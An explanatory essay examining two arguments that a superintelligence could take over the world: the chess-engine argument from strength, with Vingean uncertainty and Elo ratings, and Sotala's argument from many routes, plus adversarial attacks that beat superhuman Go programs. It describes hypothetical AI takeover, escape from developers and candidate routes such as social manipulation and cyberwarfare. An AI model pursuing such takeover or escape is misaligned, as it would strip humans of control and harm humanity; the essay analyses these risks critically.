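# Predicting an AI takeover without knowing the plan: the chess-engine comparison and the argument from many routes

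## What do the two arguments for an easy AI takeover say?

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines, which are programs that play chess. An amateur playing against it can't predict its next move but can be quite sure that it will win. A grandmaster would be in much the same position. Computers have outclassed grandmasters since the late 1990s, as Crowder (2018) recalls in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*.

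Some writers on AI risk think humanity would face a sufficiently advanced AI roughly as an amateur chess player faces Stockfish. They fear a takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control of the world against the will of humans. The AI they have in mind is usually a superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including strategy. To take over, it would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination.

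There are two arguments that a superintelligence could take over without much trouble. According to the argument from strength, we can infer that a far stronger strategist will win without knowing its plan. According to the argument from many routes, takeover is likely because there are many routes, or distinct ways a takeover could succeed, and any one of them would be enough. People often make these arguments together, but the two arguments have different premises and go wrong in different ways.

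### The argument from strength

1. A superintelligence would be a far stronger strategist than its human opponents.
2. It would want an outcome that humans oppose.
3. When two sides want incompatible outcomes and one is a far stronger strategist, the stronger side almost always wins.
4. So the superintelligence would almost certainly win.

The definition of superintelligence only partly supports premise 1, because an AI could be a better strategist than the best human alive and still be weaker than eight billion people with armies, laboratories and a head start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known statement of the case, address this by assuming a more capable AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their description of an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". That makes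 premise 1 close to true by definition, but it requires a stronger assumption about what someone will build.

In premise 2, "want" refers only to behavior. Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as "wanting" to win, without implying that it has feelings or consciousness. But the rules of chess guarantee a conflict, since one player's win is the other's loss. With an AI, a separate argument is needed to show that its aims would clash with human ones, and according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book spends most of its effort on that step.

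Premise 3 relies on the chess-engine comparison. It generalises from contests that people have watched, and the word "far" in "far stronger" is vague. The word matters because a slight edge in skill gives only a slight edge in results. Chess players can put a number on the gap between two opponents, but there is no agreed number for the gap between an AI and a civilisation.

Premise 3 applies even if the AI is better only at whatever decides the contest. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which the engine mistakes a drawn game for a winning one, although it can easily beat any human player.

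### The argument from many routes

1. There are many routes by which a superintelligence could take over.
2. Each route has some chance of success.
3. One success is enough.
4. So it is nearly certain that a takeover would succeed.

The argument from many routes rests on arithmetic. If there are *n* routes and each has probability *p* of working, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten routes at 20% each, that is about 89%, and with twenty it is about 99%. Someone can therefore think that each route would probably fail and still be nearly certain that at least one would work.

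The multiplication is valid only if the routes are independent, meaning that learning that one failed doesn't change the chances of the others. None of the three premises guarantees independence, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something close to it. Most versions of the argument omit this assumption. They also omit the numbers, which is understandable because there is no record of attempted takeovers from which to estimate *p*.

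### One premise, two kinds of support

To expect an AI takeover, a person has to believe that someone will build a superintelligence, that it will oppose human wishes, and that it will then get its way. The arguments from strength and from many routes are both meant to support the third belief by showing that an AI could seize control easily.

The two arguments rely on different evidence. The argument from strength doesn't describe how a takeover would happen, and relies instead on the record of other contests. A critic can point to contests, in chess or war for example, that the far stronger side lost, or give reasons why a struggle over the world differs from the contests on record. The argument from many routes needs many descriptions of how a takeover could happen, with a probability for each. A critic can rule out some routes, lower the probabilities, or show that whatever blocks one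 route would also block the others. The objections to one argument do little to weaken the other.

The two arguments also differ in how capable the AI must be. The argument from strength assumes an AI that is a far better strategist than humans, but an AI may need much less ability to take over by a particular route. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) asks what would happen if an AI had the abilities necessary for taking over the world "and only those". Such an AI might be bad at many other things and not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and suggests social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates, but leaves the list open.

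The two arguments are in some tension. If nobody can foresee the moves of a much better player, it is a little strange to list those moves and assign each a probability. The usual reply is that the list is a minimum, because it includes only the routes humans have thought of and a superintelligence would know others. That reply is coherent, but it relies on the chess-engine comparison, so anyone who uses it can no longer count the two arguments as separate evidence.

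### Where the arguments came from

The oldest part of the argument from strength is that it is hard to foresee what a smarter mind will do, an idea that people associate with the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. Vinge forecast a "Singularity" between 2005 and 2030. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* recounts that in the novels it usually arrives through what the mathematician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion, in which the smarter an AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter still. The argument from strength also requires that the result stay predictable, and this combination of unpredictable actions and a predictable result is now called Vingean uncertainty.

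Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, spelled out the second half in a series of essays in 2008. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart and would guess the same move for either. For him, believing that Kasparov is better means expecting the final position to be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov. The essay is not about takeover, and Yudkowsky claims to know what Kasparov is after only "within the confines of the chess board". It ends with the hope that the same kind of abstract knowledge might be available about a friendly AI.

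In a 2013 piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher discussed an earlier article by the researcher Kaj Sotala and gave the label "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that future AIs could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the field its definition of decisive strategic advantage. Sotala reduces the book's argument to two premises, that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Both arguments in this section try to establish the second premise.

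Sotala is also the main source of the argument from many routes, which began as a reply to critics. They had complained that stories of AI catastrophe are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen: the AI escapes, grows powerful, does so fast enough, and goes unnoticed. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) replied that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several pathways is enough, so blocking one would not make anyone safe. The 2016 post covered only the ways an AI might gain a decisive advantage, and Sotala noted that these could also combine, with one contributing to another. A 2018 book chapter added how an AI might get free of its developers and when it might choose to act.

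The chapter also argued that an AI might attempt a takeover before it has a decisive strategic advantage. If two AIs could each gain such an advantage with enough preparation, each has a reason to act before the other does, even at poor odds. For cases like this, Sotala introduced a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but perhaps not enough to rule afterwards.

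"Disjunctive" was later applied to related claims as well. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), used it in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* for the whole course of events. He argued that most possible outcomes are ruinous, that humanity survives only if it avoids all of them, and that the chance of ruin within our lifetimes is above 90%. The outcomes he had in mind include many ways humanity could fail before any AI acts. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the word to a narrower claim, that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. Speed alone or mathematical ability alone might be enough for that, so these are separate reasons to accept premise 1 of the argument from strength. Neither claim implies that there are many routes to takeover, each with a fair chance of success.

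*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, brought the chess comparison to a general audience. As Adler's review of the book explains, it separates hard calls from easy calls. Hard calls are predictions about the path, such as which technique will produce superintelligence and what steps it would take to outwit us. Yudkowsky and Soares don't make these, because small changes in the world could drastically alter the answers. Easy calls are predictions about the endpoint. You can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without being able to track the molecules, and that Stockfish will beat you without knowing its moves. Their own easy call, as worded in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". The book includes a detailed takeover story, but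 only as an example of how things might go.

The ice cube and the chess engine allow confident predictions for somewhat different reasons. The ice melts because nearly every path its molecules could take ends in melted ice, with nothing steering them. Stockfish wins because it picks out winning sequences of moves, even though most legal sequences don't end in a win for it. Predicting its win therefore requires assumptions about its goal and skill that predicting the melting doesn't. Soares's 2022 picture, in which most possible outcomes are ruinous, is closer to the ice cube, while the argument from strength depends on the comparison with the chess engine.

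Chess is also a limited comparison because both players start with the same pieces and neither can invent a new one. To cover invention, Yudkowsky and Soares liken a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They also tell a parable in which gods play a game with the species of the Earth. Two million years ago, the god of the early humans announces that the game is nearly won, and the other gods cannot see how. The god of the redwoods asks where in an ape's metabolism the rocket fuel will come from. Humans did win because of their brains, in a way that nobody looking only at claws and armour would have foreseen. As evidence, though, the parable is a single case, and Yudkowsky and Soares picked it because of how it ended.

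### What both arguments take for granted

Both arguments concern what would happen if a superintelligence existed and opposed us, so someone could accept both and still not expect a takeover. Kraus treats how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, and what society does before the first superhuman system arrives, as open questions separate from the question of who would win.

Forecasts of when such an AI might exist vary. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Patel (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence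 explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Whether the AI would oppose us is also unsettled. In that debate, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat us. They disagreed partly about how much weight to give the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice.

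## How can a win be predicted when the moves cannot?

The argument from strength requires someone to be confident about how a contest will end while having little idea what will happen in the middle. People often make such predictions. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each intersection, but he knows before he gets in that he will end up at the airport. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and had to take completely different streets.

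We usually predict something by starting from the present and working forward, as in calculating the paths of the planets step by step. Sometimes a formula lets us skip the steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. The same formula also gives the face at minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky can predict where the drive will end but not the turns along the way. He can predict the end because he knows his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

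An onlooker watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", might guess the same moves for both players and still give Kasparov, say, a 70% chance of winning, with 25% for a draw and 5% for Mr. G. The better they think Kasparov is, the higher they put his chance of winning. If Mr. G kept winning, they would have to admit they were wrong, so their belief that Kasparov is better can be tested even though it doesn't predict the next move.

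### Vinge's Principle

Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Authors can't write characters much smarter than themselves, because they have to come up with the characters' ideas.

Vinge's Principle extends this from characters to agents in general. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, can't predict all its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns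 this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make those decisions too and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

The proof rules out predicting every decision correctly, but not predicting better than chance, as Yampolskiy acknowledges. In 2008, Yudkowsky was playing about two games of chess a year, but he could still predict a few things about Kasparov's next move. Kasparov would be more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of his king's knight, and he wouldn't leave himself open to checkmate on the next move. He probably wouldn't expose his queen either, though he might surprise Yudkowsky there.

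A reader of the Arbital article pointed out that you could, in theory, predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by running its program with pencil and paper. This would take impossibly long, and you would be carrying out Deep Blue's calculations rather than outguessing it. The article addresses this objection by limiting its claim to prediction without a machine's help.

A player can also be hard to predict without being strong. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays noted that Kasparov would have more trouble guessing a beginner's moves than the beginner would have guessing Kasparov's. Kasparov would know that the beginner will eventually let him capture a piece without losing one in return, but he couldn't say when. Both players can predict that Kasparov will win, even though neither can predict the other's moves.

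Vinge himself drew the gloomier conclusion that writers who looked far enough ahead met "an opaque wall across the future". Yampolskiy quotes two early replies. Bostrom thought some predictions would still be possible, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities.

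Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* goes further than either of them, claiming that as an agent gets smarter, you become less sure of its actions and more sure that they will get it what it wants. This is compatible with Vinge's Principle because the proof works only for predictions that you could use as instructions. You could play Deep Blue's next move if you knew it, but knowing only that Deep Blue will win gives you no move to play, so it doesn't make you better at chess.

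### RandomBlue

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, used a thought experiment about Kasparov to argue that someone can be unsure of every move without being unsure of the result. Arbital retells it with Deep Blue.

Imagine that whenever it is Deep Blue's turn, you write down a probability for each legal move. A computer player called RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to your probabilities. On every turn, your forecast of RandomBlue's move is exactly the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's. But you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

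RandomBlue relies only on your knowledge of chess and uses it poorly. Suppose that when you predict Deep Blue's next move, you typically give 60% to the move you think best, 30% to the second best, and 10% in total to moves that look terrible. You would always play the move you think best, but RandomBlue plays it only 60% of the time, and in a 40-move game it makes about four moves that look terrible to you. If your probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things you give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, Deep Blue will also make about four moves that look terrible to you, but most of them will turn out to be good.

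Suppose the opponent can sacrifice its queen. You think there is a 5% chance that this wins for some reason you can't see, and that otherwise it is a blunder. Assume for simplicity that Deep Blue never misjudges the sacrifice. It will then make the sacrifice only if it works, so you give the move a 5% probability. RandomBlue will also play the move 5% of the time, but regardless of whether it works.

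Suppose the opponent now sacrifices its queen. If you are playing Deep Blue, the chance that the sacrifice works rises from 5% to 100%, and you are in more trouble than you thought. If you are playing RandomBlue, the move was drawn at random, so the chance stays at 5% and you are probably about to win. Yudkowsky writes that he would groan at Deep Blue's sacrifice and chuckle at RandomBlue's.

The same reasoning applies to less dramatic moves. Deep Blue scores each move and plays the one with the highest score. If it plays a move you didn't expect, you more likely underrated that move than overrated the one you expected, because the move it played had to outscore all the others. The more the move surprised you, the more you probably underrated it.

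There is something improper about your beliefs here. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

The chance that your opponent wins is the sum of these products over all the games in which it wins. You give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities at every turn, and you would answer the same moves in the same way, so the two sums should be equal. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have to expect the same result from both opponents.

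Your estimate of the result can differ from the one your move probabilities imply only because there are far too many possible games for you to do the sum. You estimate the result separately, from what you know about how well Deep Blue plays. In Yudkowsky's terms, you are not "logically omniscient", because you know the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them. The 5% in the queen example measures that ignorance, since the rules and the position already settle whether the sacrifice works. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that you learn from a strong player's surprising move about consequences of the rules that you hadn't worked out.

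If you had solved chess, you would give the sacrifice a probability of either 0% or 100%, and RandomBlue would play it exactly when a perfect player would, so it would be as strong as you. Partial knowledge would produce a random player of intermediate strength. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined one built from Kasparov's own guesses about what Kasparov would do, and expected it to beat both Yudkowsky and the version built from Yudkowsky's guesses.

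In *Vingean Agency*, Demski describes the same scale for agents in general. When Alice knows more than Bob about everything, Bob can best predict her by asking what would serve her goals. If Bob knows more than Alice, he can predict her steps directly and doesn't need to think of her as pursuing a goal. He may still think of her that way to save effort, as people do when they assume that ants will find the food.

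A surprising move is worse news the more you trust your opponent's judgment. According to a Future of Life Institute page, early chess programs had recognisable weaknesses, such as moving the queen too often. A strange queen move from one of those programs was probably a bad move. By contrast, the page compares someone who thinks they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to someone who thinks they can see an exploitable pattern in stock prices. I expect this comparison to hold for most moves, but not all, since even Stockfish mistakes some drawn positions for winning ones.

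### What the inference requires

The airport and chess predictions work because several conditions hold:

1. You know what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. You have evidence that it is stronger than its opponents in this particular domain.
3. The domain is rich enough to leave room for better play.
4. The agent can still win from its current position.

You can only predict a win if you know the player's goal. This is easy to miss in chess, where everyone wants to win. In *Aiming at the Target*, another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky observes that if you don't know which colour Kasparov is playing, you can't say whether white or black will win, which is different from expecting a draw.

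Nobody knows in any detail what a future superintelligence would want. The argument from strength assumes only one thing about its aims, that they are opposed to ours. You can therefore predict that humans lose, but not what the winner will do with the world. Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as energy, might fill some of that gap. Arbital's example is an alien machine full of superconducting cables. You could tell that it was a good design for moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

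Evidence of strength has to come from the domain in which the win is predicted. Yudkowsky trusts his friend to reach the airport partly because the friend knows the city. Kasparov, despite his skill at chess, might well have missed the flight. In chess the evidence is a long record of games, which players condense into Elo ratings. People are often willing to make predictions that go beyond this record. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* states its author's willingness to bet their life savings on AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind beat Stockfish in 2017, against all the world's grandmasters choosing one move a day together. Nobody has held that match, but the bet still seems good because it stays within chess. A bet on an AI against the world's governments would have no comparable record to support it.

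A domain is "rich" if there is room in it to outplay us. *Rich domain*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, sets two conditions. The possibilities must be too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and our knowledge of the domain must not let us set firm limits on what someone could achieve. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* requires only one of the two. This looser definition better fits the inference that a stronger player will win, because the rules of chess do set firm limits, such as that no player can gain a second king, and Stockfish's wins are still easy to predict.

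Tic-tac-toe isn't rich by either definition. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and most adults who have played a few games know how to avoid mistakes. A superintelligence would draw against them every time, because there is no winning strategy for it to discover. Vinge's Principle fails here too, since someone who knows perfect play has nothing to learn from a better player. The superintelligence might beat a small child who hasn't worked the game out. Richness therefore depends on the weaker player's ability, and chess would be no richer than tic-tac-toe for a mind that could search every line of it.

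The result also depends on the superintelligence doing nothing but marking squares. *Logical game* points out that a real-world chess player could also bribe or drug the opponent.

Finally, the stronger player needs a position that it can win. A lone king can't give checkmate, so if Kasparov has only his king left, he can draw at best, however badly his opponent plays. Yudkowsky allows for this in *Aiming at the Target*, where he expects an intelligent agent to lose to a powerful enough enemy, though "less badly" than a less intelligent agent would. Better strategy improves the expected result, but whether that is enough to win depends on where the two sides start.

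### Pinballs, thermostats and ice cubes

One early reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that an outcome can be predictable without its path even when no intelligence is involved. If you launch a ball in a pinball machine, the reader wrote, you can't calculate its path off the bumpers, but you know gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

Other readers had good answers. If you put a barrier over the hole, the ball stops against it, but if you close a street on the way to the airport, the friend takes another one. Water doesn't flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, whereas a chess player will give up a queen to win the game. Unlike the ball or the water, something that steers changes its actions when it meets obstacles so that it can still reach the same result.

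The RandomBlue experiment provides another test. If you replace each bounce of the ball with a random draw from your own predictions about that bounce, the ball still ends up at the bottom, because at most points you expect it to go down. If you do the same to Kasparov's moves, he starts losing to amateurs. One commenter made a similar point, that probabilities for the individual bounces are enough to show where the ball will end up. With Kasparov, you also have to know that he is trying to win.

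Steering doesn't take much intelligence, though. Another commenter pointed out that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter thought that predicting Kasparov's win was the same sort of thing and not at all mysterious. I think that is correct, but a thermostat can only turn the heating on or off. If someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, it can only keep the heating on while the room gets cold, whereas a person would shut the window. The argument from strength needs an agent that can keep steering while capable opponents try to stop it, and the thermostat is no evidence about that.

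The melting ice cube belongs with the pinball, since the ice would still melt if you replaced every molecule's motion with a random draw. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that pairs the ice cube with a lottery ticket. You can be sure that a ticket will lose without knowing how the buyer chose the numbers, because nearly all tickets lose.

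Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, and that seems a fair objection to me. Ice in hot water melts every time, while predictions about agents such as Stockfish depend on the four conditions. For a superintelligence, people have to argue that those conditions hold, with no record of earlier contests to check.

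## How far does a record of superior play guarantee the next win?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings gives each one's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two players with the same rating should each score 50%. A player 400 points ahead is a 10-to-1 favourite, and every further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

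Suppose an amateur rated 1100 plays an engine rated 3549, roughly Stockfish's rating on some lists. The gap of 2,449 points is about 6.12 times 400, so the amateur's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^6.12), or about 1 in 1.3 million. A grandmaster rated 2853, close to the human record of 2882, is only 696 points behind the engine and has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^1.74), or about 2%.

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it isn't the same as a chance of winning. Over 100 games, the grandmaster should collect about 1.8 points, which could come from roughly two wins or four draws but in practice would come mostly from draws. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* similarly estimates that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would score one point in 100 games, most likely from two draws. A side that only needs to avoid losing therefore has a somewhat better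 chance than its expected score suggests.

### What a rating rests on

Chess federations adjust a player's rating after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The international chess federation sets the constant K at 10 for top players. Each result moves the rating in proportion to how surprising it is, so a rating becomes reliable only after many games under the same rules.

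The games also have to connect the players to one another. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction within it unchanged. Humans mostly play other humans and engines mostly play other engines, so a comparison between the two pools is less certain than one within either. Using the Stockfish post's rating of 3700 for the engine instead of 3549 lowers the 2853-rated grandmaster's expected score from 1.8% to 0.8%.

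The odds for very large rating gaps are extrapolated, because nobody has watched an amateur play Stockfish a million times. Amateurs lose to club players, who lose to masters, who lose to grandmasters, who lose to engines, and the rating formula relies on the assumption that the odds multiply along this chain. With six links at 10 to 1 each, the top player is a million-to-one favourite over the bottom player.

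We would learn little from a direct test. If the amateur lost 1,000 games in a row, that would fit a rating gap of 2,449 points, but also a gap of 1,500, at which the amateur's expected score is about 1 in 5,600. At odds of a million to one, the engine's computer may be more likely to crash than the amateur is to outplay the engine. We can be sure the amateur will lose, but we shouldn't take the exact figure too seriously.

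The formula also can't represent cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A scores 90% against B, B scores 90% against C, and C scores 90% against A. The first two results put A about 382 points ahead of B and B about 382 points ahead of C, so the formula predicts that A will score almost 99% against C, but A actually scores 10%. The best compromise is to give all three the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even contest in every pairing. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games, notes that some games do have such cycles among their players.

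### How luck shrinks an advantage

A stronger player can also lose through bad luck. *Ludometrics* treats luck and skill as separate quantities. Tic-tac-toe involves little of either, chess involves a lot of skill and little luck, slot machines involve a lot of luck and little skill, and poker involves a lot of both. The result of a single poker hand is quite arbitrary, even though poker takes years to master.

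*Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) uses chess as its benchmark because it is close to a game of pure skill. In rummy, the shuffle adds luck, and players can't see each other's cards. The paper's data on rummy and two other games come from online gaming companies, which have an interest in their games being classed as games of skill because gambling laws often treat such games more leniently.

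To see how much luck can matter, suppose a coin flip decides the result of some fraction *q* of chess games. A player's expected score then changes from *E* to (1 − *q*)*E* + *q*/2. If the coin decides half the games, the amateur's expected score against Stockfish rises from almost nothing to 25%. Even a perfect player couldn't expect to score more than 75%, so nobody could be rated more than about 191 Elo points above anyone else. If the coin decides one game in ten, the amateur's expected score is still 5%, and the largest possible gap is about 512 points.

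Luck averages out over many games. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of 100 games and over a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,000. Ratings can therefore work for games with a lot of luck, and *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) applies them to skat, a German card game. But in a contest that happens only once, the stronger side has no later games to make up for bad luck.

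### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Chess and Go involve little luck, but a far stronger player can still lose to an opponent unlike any it has faced. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

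KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers instead trained their attacker by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves as training data. While planning, the attacker could feed positions into KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It began by playing randomly against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

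The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer Go's scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

The researchers trained another attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

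KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and Go programmers measure this search in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search lowered the attacker's win rate to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

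The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. They found a large exception to this pattern among some of the strongest players in the world.

Humans can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several other top programs.

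In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, even against a version that searched very little. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. One was an arms race in which they alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a result for the December 2023 network with more search.

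| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring trick. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the attacker uses the rule against repeating positions to revive a dead group. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. Pelrine also learned the gift attack, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

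The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers into a standard Go network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 of the original attacker's games. Resistance to an old attacker is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, though, since KataGo's defences also held until someone trained a new attacker.

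Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misunderstands. If so, KataGo's record was excellent partly because no program in the pool played like the attacker.

The most recent network they attacked dates from May 2024. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start.

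The attacks are a real problem for the argument from strength, because they show that a player far stronger than everyone it has faced can still lose to a new opponent. They are less reassuring about an AI takeover. People had been playing KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Finding them took an attacker that could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo and lose as often as necessary. An AI's developers might have such a copy, but the AI they eventually faced might have learned more since. Humans could also lose to an AI that was worse at strategy overall but found a human blind spot.

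### When a blind spot doesn't matter

Stockfish has blind spots too, but they rarely hurt its results. The Stockfish post shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but can't break through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Human players see this quickly. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule would end the game. That rule allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Leela, an engine that relies more on a neural network, does no better.

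A commenter on the post says Stockfish's developers haven't fixed this because blocked positions are so rare. The developers reportedly test every change by having versions of Stockfish play each other, and recognising these positions hasn't added enough strength to justify more complicated code. The commenter thinks it would be easy to build a version that handled them but was slightly weaker overall.

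KataGo's blind spot is more serious than Stockfish's because an opponent can steer the game towards it. The attacker gets KataGo to build the ring in an ordinary game and then wins outright. To exploit Stockfish's mistake, a human would first have to survive long enough to reach a blocked position, and would then get only a draw. Knowing a stronger opponent's weakness is useful only if you can make it decide the contest.

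### Does a single number capture strength?

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) defends chess ratings. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated at least 2400. A young woman called Tessa points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance. Humman replies that one number can't sum up a chess player, because some are better at one tactic and some at another. He then loses without noticing how badly he was outplayed.

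Tessa answers that ratings work because results happen to be mostly transitive. They don't require every player to have a single number inside their head. She imagines comparing two players' likely moves in every position and drawing an arrow towards whichever player would do better. If about 90% of the arrows point to the same player, that player will usually win, even though the other is better in some positions.

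Yudkowsky's story also gives a reason not to take comfort from the Go attacks. Tessa says that other International Masters might be able to find the visitor's weaknesses, but that doesn't mean Humman can. Similarly, Pelrine could beat KataGo, but most Go players couldn't have found the trick by themselves.

The blogger apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* argues that how good a move is depends on the opponent. Elite players sometimes choose an opening that an engine scores as 0.3 pawns worse because they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it. Your moves also determine which positions come up, so it doesn't matter if your opponent plays some opening better than you do, as long as you can play well against it.

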